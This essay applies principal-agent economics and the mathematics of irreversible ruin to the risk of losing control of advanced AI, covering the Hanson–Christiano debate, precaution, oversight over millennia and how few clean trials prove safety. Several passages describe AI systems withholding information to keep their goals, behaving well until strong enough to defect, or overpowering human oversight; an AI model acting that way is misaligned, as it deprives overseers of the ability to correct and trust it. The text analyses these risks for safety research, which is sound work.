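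### Hanson's case against Christiano

In 2019 Hanson used the economics of agency to criticise a scenario by Paul Christiano. In the first part, machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals they can't. An AI system can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should. Companies, advisers and police forces use increasingly manipulative means to pursue profits, satisfied clients and low complaint figures, and people gradually lose influence over where society is going. In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake, and society eventually breaks down in a way that Christiano thinks it could not recover from.

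Hanson reads this as a claim about agency rents. An agency rent is the extra gain an agent can extract because the principal can't see everything it knows and does. A small model in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) can illustrate how a rent arises. A mine owner can't see whether a worker digs hard. If he does, he finds gold worth $2,000 two times in three and gold worth $500 otherwise. If he idles, the odds are reversed. On a fixed wage he idles, so the owner pays him nothing and makes $1,000 on average. If the owner pays $100 for a good find and nothing for a poor one, the worker digs hard and the owner makes about $1,433 on average.

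A worker who idled would still collect the $100 one time in three, or about $33 on average. He will therefore idle unless the owner makes working hard leave him at least $33 better off than if he had nothing. That $33 is his agency rent, and it is small compared with the owner's gain of $433.

The worker in this model already makes the best possible choice, so making him cleverer would change nothing. This is the core of Hanson's argument. On Overcoming Bias, he points out that economists typically assume perfectly rational agents, which he takes to mean infinitely smart ones, and typically find "limited and modest agency rents and failures". His list of things that make agents harder to control includes hidden actions, noisy results, difficulty replacing agents, and easy coordination among agents, but not intelligence.

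He expects losses to imperfect agents to grow roughly in line with activity, so people who delegate twice as much and get twice the value will lose about twice as much and still be better off. He imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, looking for people to manage the kingdom, and suspects the child would do better on average with cleverer advisers. Anyone who believes that AI agents are different should have to show why.

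Hanson is right that these models contain no penalty for an intelligent agent. But the mine example shows how little an agent can do in them. The worker has two options, the owner knows both and their odds, and the worst outcome is a poor find. A cleverer worker can't forge the assay, sell the mine or organise the other miners, because Rauba and colleagues left those actions out. The factors on Hanson's list could also raise or lower rents for AI. Copies of one system might coordinate far more easily than human employees do, which would raise rents, but they would also be easy to replace, which would lower them.

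### Child rulers and their protectors

Christiano replied that economists also treat the principal as infinitely smart. If the principal is limited, he expects the gap in ability to work like a gap in information, which economists agree is damaging. He also disputed the example of the young ruler. He argued that the child is worse off when the king next door gets much smarter advisers, because competition between the kingdoms becomes too complicated for the child to follow and the child has to leave more and more to advisers. Each decision to hire better advisers could then be sensible even as the child's control over the kingdom keeps shrinking.

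Hanson answered that only some private information causes trouble, such as information about an agent's ability and effort, and that smarter agents need not have much more of it. He also said that existing models in which a limited principal employs a perfectly rational agent don't show huge extra rents, and that Christiano should produce a concrete model if he thought otherwise.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, gives examples of real child rulers in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019). Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, Richard III, deposed him and then probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator took the throne. Armstrong's third example, China's Guangxu Emperor, fits less well because he came to the throne as a small child but was an adult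 when the Empress Dowager Cixi put him under house arrest.

Armstrong argues more broadly that Hanson drew on economics rather than politics. Economists mostly study employers and workers where institutions are strong and an agent who goes too far can expect punishment. Where institutions were weak, agents betrayed their principals completely. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI systems from abusing their power. Armstrong thinks nobody can count on that, but considers it a separate question that needs its own study.

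Jensen and Meckling noted in a footnote that courts and police enforce the contracts they describe, and that this affects how much people rely on contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) extends the point to AI. Nobody can write a contract that covers everything, so people depend on courts, customs and the threat of losing valuable relationships to fill the gaps and deter cheating. The paper suggests that researchers should try to build AI systems that can draw on the same norms and institutions when their instructions don't cover a situation.

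Hanson accepted that history contains many betrayals by agents, including clever ones, but rightly replied that a few examples are hardly evidence that losses are larger on average when agents are smarter. A reader of Armstrong's post objected that a list of deposed children has an obvious selection bias, and suggested comparing how often advisers deposed child and adult rulers. Equal rates would be some evidence that a gap in ability between principal and agent does not make betrayal more likely. Armstrong didn't compare the rates. He explained that he had used children mainly because Hanson had, and that he wanted an example of betrayal that economists rarely discuss.

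Another reader thought that Hanson had answered the wrong question. This reader took Christiano's concern to be whether "at least one powerful AI turns dangerous", which the average behaviour of AI agents doesn't settle. The reader expected more capable agents to bring bigger successes and also more damaging failures. Hanson could then be right that a typical child ruler gains from a cleverer adviser, even if more of the cleverer advisers could take the throne. The risk also depends on the number of agents. If each of a thousand independent agents has a 0.1 per cent chance of betrayal, at least one betrayal is more likely than not.

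The average loss is a good guide for an employer with many managers, because the others keep working if one steals. But it was a poor guide for Edward V, who had only one protector and could not recover if that protector betrayed him.

### What the economists' models leave out

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson made the most thorough attempt to settle the dispute, consulting several economists as well as Hanson and Christiano. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), they conclude that existing models provide little evidence for or against the scenarios they examined.

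Carlier and Davidson think the most serious difficulty is that economists have hardly studied principals who are less capable than their agents. After an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning is more limited than the agent's. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that such models can be written, but that economists have mostly asked questions in which the agent is the limited party, such as how companies exploit customers' mistakes. One reader pointed out that Carlier and Davidson had not described how they searched, so nobody could easily check what they had missed. Even so, finding only two papers is in tension with Hanson's appeal to a very large literature, since he had cited 234,000 papers that mention principals and agents.

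They also found that the models are brittle, so conclusions can change sharply with the assumptions. They quote a textbook's statement that economists have reached very few general results about the best form of contract. To estimate AI rents, one therefore has to specify the task, how well the principal can monitor it, and how many agents compete for it. Rents tend to rise with the complexity of the task and fall with competition, which could be greater among AI systems because copying one is much easier than training another human expert.

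Economists also nearly always assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, but in the best-known stories of AI catastrophe, the disaster comes from an action nobody had thought of. The economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson an example in which a principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, expecting it to capture the gas. The agent knows of a chemical reaction that would also work but would indirectly kill everyone, so the principal has unknowingly given it an incentive to cause that reaction. Garrett thought economists pay little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows immediately from assuming the principal is unaware of the harmful action. He warned against taking this lack of attention as proof that such outcomes can't happen.

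One reader found this unconvincing, arguing that people in ordinary life are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists would have had good reason to model this unawareness if it mattered a great deal. The argument is fair for ordinary life, where the action a principal overlooks is usually something like a hidden account. It is much weaker for superhuman AI, which might find harmful actions that no human agent has ever thought of or been able to carry out.

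The last gap is that the theory, and so the agency rent, covers only the delegated task. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he expected AI systems to earn ordinary rents, not unusually high ones, and to become collectively rich and influential as a result, much as a rising China can make Americans better off in absolute terms while their share of world influence falls. The harm would come later, through conflict or through people's lost say over the future. Carlier and Davidson note in a footnote that if an agent spends her wages on a gun and later shoots the principal, the principal has suffered terribly but the agency rent is no larger.

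This removes much of Hanson's objection to Christiano, because Christiano's scenario doesn't need the enormous rents that Hanson says economists have never found. Carlier and Davidson acknowledge that Hanson's reading was reasonable given Christiano's original wording. Rents still matter, because Hanson and Christiano agree that rents are how AI systems could become rich. If competition kept rents close to zero, Christiano's scenario would be less likely.

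### Would people stop using AI they could not hold to a contract?

Economists usually assume that courts will enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson think this is plausible while AI systems are about as clever as people, or if powerful AI systems help to enforce the contracts, but not if AI systems become too powerful for human institutions to punish. They also give an argument for Hanson's side, which they credit to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. If people couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, they would "promptly realise and stop using AIs", so the contracts are probably enforceable wherever people do use them.

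A reader called this plausible but debatable, because it assumes that people can learn by trial and error. Human cases support that doubt, since principals do not always notice breaches promptly. Société Générale, for example, kept Jérôme Kerviel at his desk through more than 70 alerts. An AI system that intended to break its terms would also have reason to keep them until breaking them was safe, so its users would have no earlier breach to notice.

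People may also notice problems and keep delegating. The reader suggested that losses from unenforceable contracts might be small compared with the benefits, so users would tolerate them until something much worse happened. In Christiano's scenario, most people get richer for a while and have little reason to stop. Carlier and Davidson mention in a footnote that a government at war might rationally delegate to an AI system despite a serious risk of catastrophe, because it would otherwise lose, even if humanity as a whole was worse off.

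People may also want to stop delegating and be unable to. Citizens of Niger know that the army broke its obligations to the elected government, but they can't dismiss the army.

The argument works best for small, visible breaches by systems that users can switch off. A company will probably replace an AI agent that keeps ignoring its instructions, and developers know this. That is a reason to expect most AI systems in ordinary commercial use to behave tolerably. The argument applies much less to a system that behaves well until it is strong enough not to need the contract.

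Another reader argued that people will mostly direct AI systems by setting their goals, not by writing literal contracts. If the goals are the contract, the AI system enforces it on itself, because it wants what the contract specifies. This answers the worry about courts but makes mistakes in the goals more serious. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a sufficiently strategic system might withhold information from its designers to stop them from changing its initial goals. They suggest that people might have to "buy out" such a system, much as one party to a contract pays the other to renegotiate.

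### Newer models of AI agents

In recent work that applies the theory more directly to AI, Kolt doubts that the usual incentives will carry over. Human agents respond to pay and penalties because they care about their own interests, whereas AI systems pursue the goals that come from their design and training. Designers could make an AI system care about its own money, but this would create the conflict of interest that incentives are supposed to solve. Kolt adds that the problem with current AI agents is often incompetence rather than disloyalty.

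*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the definition of agency cost to AI agents and finds that residual loss remains even when agent and principal have no conflicting interests. In its example, an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly closes them without solving the customers' problems. An agent may also act on information, such as a supplier's web page, that the principal never sees and would have rejected. In Hanson's models, the agent's intelligence hurts the principal only where their interests conflict. But even without such a conflict, a more capable agent could do more damage by pursuing a badly written instruction more effectively.

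*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a principal can learn to manage an AI agent. In an experiment with small language models on mathematics problems, a simulated principal tried 21 ways of sharing the proceeds with the agent over 3,000 rounds and ended up close to the share that theory recommends. This is encouraging for routine tasks, where the principal can make thousands of attempts. But the researchers had frozen the agent before the principal started learning, so it couldn't adapt to the principal, and no round's outcome could end the experiment.

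Rauba and colleagues think the same theory applies naturally to language models that deceive their users, and they recommend better monitoring, better screening and payment by results. In their mine example, though, the owner can work out in advance what the worker will do under any contract, which a principal facing a superhuman agent could not do. Hanson asked Christiano for a concrete model in which a gap in intelligence produces large losses. Neither the mine example nor the simulated principal is such a model, and neither shows that losses stay modest when the agent can think of things the principal can't.

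## Why can a good average mislead when one failure ends everything?

In the monitoring example, a firm with many managers could afford the 1 per cent chance of fraud, but the same chance could ruin an employer with only one manager, even though the average loss per manager was the same.

### Two arrangements with the same average

Suppose a town must choose between two arrangements for managing its wealth. Arrangement A fails in 5 per cent of years, and each failure costs the town 2 per cent of its wealth. Arrangement B fails in only 0.1 per cent of years, but a failure costs the town everything. Five per cent of 2 per cent is 0.1 per cent, so both lose an average of 0.1 per cent of the town's wealth a year.

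Over 100 years, A will fail about five times, which leaves the town with about 90 per cent of its wealth. The town has only about a 1 per cent chance of more than ten failures, and even ten would leave it with 82 per cent. Under B, the town has about a 90 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. Averaged over all the possibilities, the town ends up with the same wealth under A and B.

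So far, A's only advantage is that it is more predictable. If nothing replaces the losses, A isn't safe in the long run, because after 1,000 years and about 50 failures the town would have only 36 per cent of its wealth left. But a real town would earn money in the meantime. Failures under A come 20 years apart on average, so a town that makes up each loss within a few years will have nearly all its wealth at almost any date. The town can also learn from each failure, and if it corrects enough to halve the chance of the next one, it should expect a little over two failures in the century instead of five.

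Under B, the town has no failures of its own to learn from before the first one, and afterward it has nothing to rebuild with and no arrangement left to improve. The average loss is the same for both arrangements because it counts only what the town loses in the year of a failure. It leaves out recovery, which is the difference between A and B. If the calculation also counted everything the town would have earned in the years after B's failure, B would look much worse than A.

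Whether a loss is recoverable also depends on who bears it. An insurer covering a thousand towns under B, with independent failures, should expect about one to fail each year and could rebuild it from the others' premiums. Critics of the reassuring argument worry that humanity would be like a single town with no insurer.

The ability to recover can also wear out. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the example of banks, which reduced their cash reserves over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from others, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules until reserves were so low that a shock could bring down the system. She thinks that widespread use of AI could weaken political, economic and military systems in the same gradual way. A town that paid for each of A's failures out of a shrinking reserve would be moving towards B, although its yearly figures would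 not show it.

### How small risks add up

If an arrangement has the same independent chance *p* of a final failure each year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance of final failure each year | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically never |
| 0.1% (arrangement B) | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
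| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

After about 700 years, B is more likely than not to have failed. A smaller risk would probably delay failure, but any arrangement with a constant risk above zero will eventually fail.

If the risk changes from year to year, the chance of surviving every year is the product of each year's chance of survival. With independent years, an arrangement has some chance of never failing only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total and no single year makes failure certain.

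An arrangement has a chance of lasting for ever only if its yearly risk shrinks fast enough for the total to stay below some fixed limit. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly risks never add up to more than 20 per cent, and the arrangement has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Now suppose the risk in year *n* is 10 per cent divided by *n*, which gives 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 per cent and so on. By year 100 this risk is as low as B's, and by year 1,000 it is ten times lower. But every doubling of the elapsed time adds about another 7 percentage points to the total, so the total grows without limit. The chance of survival is 59 per cent after 100 years, 47 per cent after 1,000 and 37 per cent after 10,000, and it keeps falling towards zero.

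It falls very slowly, however. After a million years this arrangement would still have about a 24 per cent chance of being intact, so the certainty of eventual ruin matters only to people who take an extremely long view. Someone who cares about the next century can add up the risks for each year, because the chance of failure over any period is never more than the sum of its yearly risks, even if the years aren't independent.

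Over longer periods, it matters a good deal whether the risk in each year is independent. Suppose B's only risk were a hidden flaw, with a 10 per cent chance that it exists and ruins the town in the first year. B would still have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, and the same chance of surviving 10,000 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that humanity gets only one try at controlling superhuman AI describes a risk closer to the hidden flaw. Other writers worry more about risks that recur.

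### Gamblers, ruin and precaution

Mathematicians use "gambler's ruin" to mean losing everything one has to bet with. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky uses the term for a strategy of betting everything, which risks that loss. Suppose a gambler has a 60 per cent chance of doubling her money on each bet and always stakes all of it. Her average wealth grows by 20 per cent a bet, and after ten bets it is about six times what she started with. But she has only a 0.6 per cent chance of having any money left. The average is high because in that rare case she has over a thousand times her original stake.

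More cautious gamblers can be ruined too. Suppose a gambler with £10 bets £1 at a time on a fair coin against a casino with £10,000. On average she loses nothing, but if they play until one of them is broke, she has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing everything, because the casino can survive a losing run that would bankrupt her.

An article on the website Resilience retells an example of the same problem from the writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who compares two visits to a casino. In the first, a hundred gamblers play once each and about one of them goes bust. If it is number 28, number 29 is unaffected. In the second, one man plays a hundred days in a row and goes bust on day 28, so he has no day 29. With a 1 per cent risk each day, he had a 63 per cent chance of going bust within the hundred days. Actuaries have studied ruin for more than a century, so Taleb goes too far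 when he accuses almost all of economics and social science of confusing the two cases, but the distinction matters here. The record of how well people control those they delegate to comes mostly from many companies and countries side by side, like the hundred gamblers, while humanity as a whole is in the position of the one man.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, turn this reasoning into a rule for public policy. Under this rule, nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe worldwide harm to health or the environment without near-certainty that it is safe, and its proponents must supply the proof. The University of East Anglia's *Are some risks just too big to take?* explains that the rule covers only risks that are "systemic", meaning that the harm can spread, and "fat-tailed", meaning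 roughly that extreme outcomes are hard to predict and more likely than ordinary experience suggests. By this test, Taleb and colleagues consider the harm from nuclear power comparatively limited but call for severe limits on genetically modified crops.

The Parrott Lab, a plant research group at the University of Georgia, rejects the conclusion about crops. It summarises the feared scenario as modified genes spreading into other crops, farmers everywhere planting the result, and a new disease wiping out the world's food supply. The lab objects that this scenario ignores biological constraints. The mathematics of ruin can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether ruin is a realistic possibility.

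*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover (endurable) or not (terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, and a fatal crash is a personal, terminal one. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. "Endurable" doesn't mean acceptable, and Bostrom puts a world war fought with conventional weapons in that category. An existential risk is both global and terminal.

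According to Bostrom, people learned to handle danger by trial and error, from epidemics, accidents and wars that happened many times. He argues that they can't handle existential risks this way because nobody would be left to learn from the error. His first man-made example is the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Ignition was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as a risk because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. The physicists couldn't safely test whether the atmosphere would ignite, so they had to rely on calculation.

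### Keeping a choice open

Irreversibility can justify caution even when no one risks ruin. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness, where people can postpone development but can't undo it.

Suppose the town is considering a permanent switch from A to B. It thinks B is equally likely to be sound, which would make the switch worth $100 million, or flawed, which would cost the town its entire wealth of $80 million. Switching now gains $10 million on average, so it looks better than staying with A for good. But suppose the town could wait ten years and find out whether B is sound, and the delay would reduce the gain from a sound B to $70 million. It would then switch only if B was sound, and gain $35 million on average. Keeping the choice open therefore gains the town an extra $25 million. If it could undo the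 switch at no cost, it would do better to switch at once, since it could keep a sound B and drop a flawed one, for an average gain of $50 million.

This argument works even if the town has no special fear of disaster, because the town is only comparing averages. The mistake is to compare switching now with never switching, when the town could also switch later. The argument assumes that the town learns something by waiting and doesn't lose too much. If ten more years would reveal nothing about B, the town would be giving up $30 million of a possible gain for no benefit. Waiting can also close off choices, for example if a rival town switches first and becomes too strong to resist.

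### When a final failure is unlikely enough

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tests the fear of irreversible failure with two examples of critical tries, which are attempts whose failure would prevent any further attempt. The first is a sip from a new bottle of water, which people take even though the water might contain a deadly poison, because that is extremely unlikely. The second is a small, novel experiment near a supervolcano. It might somehow cause an eruption that kills everyone, but Carlsmith assumes that existing evidence makes this extremely unlikely.

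He is right, and repeating the risk need not change the answer. Someone who drinks from 100,000 bottles, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of containing poison, has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being poisoned. The relevant difference between the bottle and B is the size of the risk. Carlsmith adds that the case is different when there is reason to think failure is reasonably likely.

The bottle is an easy case partly because other people have supplied the evidence. Billions of people drink bottled water, and if a few were poisoned, the rest would find out and change what they buy. A sip may be final for the drinker, but society handles poisonings much as the town handles failures under A. Evidence can also come from nature. Bostrom discusses the speculation that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth, and replies that natural cosmic ray collisions already produce far denser concentrations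 of energy. Superhuman AI has no such natural precedent, so confidence in its safety would need another basis.

Confidence can also be misplaced. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire or had reason to fear one until they learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a hot spark. The magnesium would then burn hot enough to release more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire could consume everything in its path. So a careful argument that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion doesn't justify quite that much confidence. If one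 such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, most of the remaining danger lies in the cases where the argument is wrong.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the precautionary principle on different grounds, arguing that a strong version forbids every option because doing nothing has risks too. A country that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal, and one that refuses modified crops may grow less food. Taleb and colleagues try to avoid "paranoia and paralysis" by confining precaution to specific domains. This addresses Sunstein's objection when only one option risks ruin, but not when both do.

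Suppose a flood also has a 0.3 per cent chance of destroying the town each year, and B would pay for a dam that removes this risk. Without B the town has a 74 per cent chance of surviving the century, and with B it has a 90 per cent chance. Refusing B because its failure would be final would then make the town's destruction more likely. Some people hope that AI will protect humanity from other catastrophes in this way, although nobody knows how large the risks from AI or those catastrophes are.

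*Precautionary principle*, a page from the New England Complex Systems Institute, treats ruin as an infinite cost that even very large and very probable benefits can't outweigh. Calling the cost infinite is a mistake, because any chance of an infinite loss gives an infinite average loss, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a trillion. The town could then no longer prefer a safer arrangement to a more dangerous one. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower kind of precaution against catastrophic and irreversible harm, in which people still weigh what the precautions cost.

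A choice that risks irreversible failure therefore needs stronger evidence. A town choosing A can start with a rough guess of its failure rate and correct it later, but a town choosing B needs good reason to believe beforehand that the rate is low. Irreversibility doesn't show that the rate is high, so critics who think humanity shouldn't rely on controlling superhuman AI have to argue separately that the chance of failure isn't tiny. People who want to rely on it have to give reasons for thinking the chance is tiny.

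### Oversight that has to last for thousands of years

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) argue that the chance isn't tiny. They describe four ways humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years. Scientific barriers might prevent AI systems from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals might not lead them to destroy humanity. Otherwise, people might reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity. They call this last possibility oversight, and it is the closest of the four to what people who make the reassuring argument expect.

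Cappelen and colleagues begin their case against oversight by noting that most safety measures depend at some point on something fallible. A person who must approve the use of a weapon can miss a warning, and a shutdown switch can break. The remaining risks may be small, but they accumulate over many AI systems and many years unless they are perfectly correlated. They also expect the risk to grow as systems become more capable, whereas B's risk in the town example stays the same.

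One answer is that AI systems could help make other AI systems safer, so that risk falls fast enough to keep the total risk over time small. Cappelen and colleagues reply that new capabilities will sometimes appear before anyone knows how to control them, and that enough of these dangerous periods could make destruction likely even if the risk is close to zero the rest of the time. They add that success may undermine itself, because developers will keep making AI more powerful as long as the systems stay safe, and may accept slightly less control in exchange for much more power.

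These are good reasons to doubt that oversight would hold indefinitely, but Cappelen and colleagues don't measure any of the risks. Repeated dangerous periods don't necessarily lead to ruin, because they could become rarer or milder quickly enough for the total risk to stay small. The conclusion also depends heavily on the time span. At B's rate of 0.1 per cent a year, oversight would have a 97 per cent chance of lasting 30 years, which might be long enough if researchers used the time to find something better. Over thousands of years, other arrangements look risky too. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say that over such a period there are serious risks of nation-states causing catastrophes on the scale of extinction.

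They estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of the four ways of surviving fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The result is 6.25 per cent if each way has a 50 per cent chance of working, one in 10,000 if each has a 90 per cent chance, and 66 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance. They consider the most optimistic figure unreasonable and think the danger is significant, say at least 5 per cent. But the inputs are illustrations, so the method mostly shows how strongly the result depends on them.

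The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that their list leaves out some ways of surviving, so their estimate of the danger is an upper bound. For example, AI systems with acceptable goals might hold dangerous ones in check. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that their method overestimates the danger by much. They also offer a simple model that resembles the choice between A and B. If there is only one superhuman AI, with an even chance of having acceptable goals, humanity has an even chance of surviving. If there are many, half of them have acceptable goals, and they bargain instead of fighting, humanity survives with about half of the available resources. The average is the same, but in the second case humanity is certain to lose part of the resources instead of risking everything. Cappelen and colleagues warn that the systems might fight, that even a minority of dangerous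 ones might be able to destroy humanity, and that the acceptable ones might be weaker.

Vredenburgh doubts that the precautionary principle would lead anyone to stop in time. A single new AI system adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so a government that judges each system separately will probably approve it, even if it might forbid the whole series. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge the systems separately or together, and she expects politicians to take the short view, as they have with climate change. Cappelen and colleagues concede much of this as a matter of politics. But they answer that, in theory, people should count later risks when they judge this year's development, because each year's development makes later development harder to stop. They add that the accumulated risk will at some point cross whatever limit the principle sets, although it may be hard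 to tell when.

A government could reduce the problem by first setting a limit on the total risk and then counting each year's risk against it. If it accepted a 5 per cent chance of ruin overall, an arrangement like B would reach that limit in about 50 years, although no single year would have looked alarming. But the government would have to know, without ever having seen B fail, that B's risk was 0.1 per cent a year and not 1 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, B would reach the limit in about five years.

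## What can a clean record show about a failure that has never happened?

A government that wants to keep the total risk of ruin below some limit has to estimate that risk before anything has gone wrong. The obvious evidence is the time that has passed without a failure. Statisticians can calculate how strong this evidence is, and it is weaker than most people expect, even when conditions are the same in every trial.

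### The rule of three

Suppose an AI agent has handled 1,000 tasks without a serious failure. If it failed on 1 per cent of tasks, such a run would be almost impossible. If it failed on 0.3 per cent, the chance would be about 5 per cent (0.997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). Statisticians conventionally rule out any failure rate that would make the record less than 5 per cent likely, so the "95 per cent upper bound" here is about 0.3 per cent. After *n* independent, identical trials with no failure, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

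*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. Under this rule, if there are no failures in n trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death therefore can't rule out a death rate of about 6 per cent. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion.

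The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. The bound also leaves out whatever people knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) deals with this omission. If a nurse has put on 50 plasters without a death, the bound alone allows a death rate of 6 per cent, but nobody worries about that because people already know a lot about plasters. The less people know about a system in advance, the more their estimate of its failure rate depends on the record.

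### Software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control airliners. The usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

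Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If software had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years, and a single failure would still give them only a rough idea of the failure rate.

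Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In one set of tests that Littlewood and Strigini describe, engineers had to run a command and control system about 12 times as long to improve its reliability by a factor of less than four. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

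Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that, to someone with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for a given time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, it has about a one-in-1,000 chance of lasting another million. Anyone who wants even odds on a billion hours must either see the program run for a billion hours without failing, which takes about 114,000 years, or have strong reasons for confidence before the test begins.

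Builders of bridges and engines often have good reason to expect a design to work in conditions they haven't tested. They can rely on well-tested theory, change a trusted design a little at a time, and build for heavier loads than they expect. They also know that a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five. Software lacks this continuity, because a program can handle thousands of similar inputs and fail on one that looks no harder.

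The developer's own history doesn't add much either. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a method's next product will be good at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) if all *n* of its previous products were good and nothing else is known. If a company has released ten safe AI models, the formula gives about an 8 per cent chance that the eleventh will be unsafe. The formula assumes the eleventh is much like the others, but companies usually build a new model to be more capable.

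Car accidents are more common than air disasters caused by software, but proving that a car is safe still takes a long time. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. From this rate, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculated that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The rule of three gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To show that they were 20 per cent safer, they would probably need about 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars roughly 500 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injured people no more often than human drivers do.

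The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). That is still too few to analyse fatal crashes separately. The evidence is good for more common harms. In its figures up to March, Waymo (2026) reported 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, found a crash rate 68 per cent lower than people's over about 50 million miles.

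Waymo could gather this record because regulators let its cars carry passengers before anyone had proved that they killed fewer people than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock had recommended something similar, with pilot schemes and rules that regulators would revise as they learned. This is a sensible way to learn about cars because a crash kills a few people at most and everyone else can change the rules, but it would be a disastrous way to learn the rate of a failure that nobody survives.

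### When the test differs from the real thing

The reasoning so far assumes that the trials resemble the intended use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability depends on its environment, so the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

The Mars Observer probe probably failed because of a condition that engineers couldn't reproduce on Earth. In the leading explanation, which Yudkowsky recounts in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes during 11 months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could put a probe in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't keep it weightless for 11 months. Yudkowsky also cites the reactor design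 used at Chernobyl, which ran for many years at several sites before one reactor exploded during a safety test.

Yudkowsky thinks that conditions will change more when AI systems become able to overpower humanity than they did in the step from laboratory to space. That seems plausible, but he gives no way to measure the change. One commenter replied that the real disagreement is over how much of what people learn from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones. No number of clean trials of the weaker systems can settle that.

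### A thousand copies of one model

AI developers can collect trials far faster than aircraft engineers could. A popular model may handle millions of tasks a day, so a developer could soon have the 3 million clean tasks needed for a one-in-a-million bound. Those clean tasks are good evidence against faults that ordinary tasks trigger at random, but weak evidence against a trait that every copy of the model shares.

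Suppose 1 per cent of people, and 1 per cent of AI models, would sell their principal's secrets for the right offer. A firm with 1,000 employees will have about ten such people, and 990 others who might report them. A firm that uses 1,000 copies of one model has a 99 per cent chance of no traitors and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000. Both firms have ten traitors on average, but in the second firm, checking the loyalty of another copy reveals nothing new, because all the copies are effectively the same agent.

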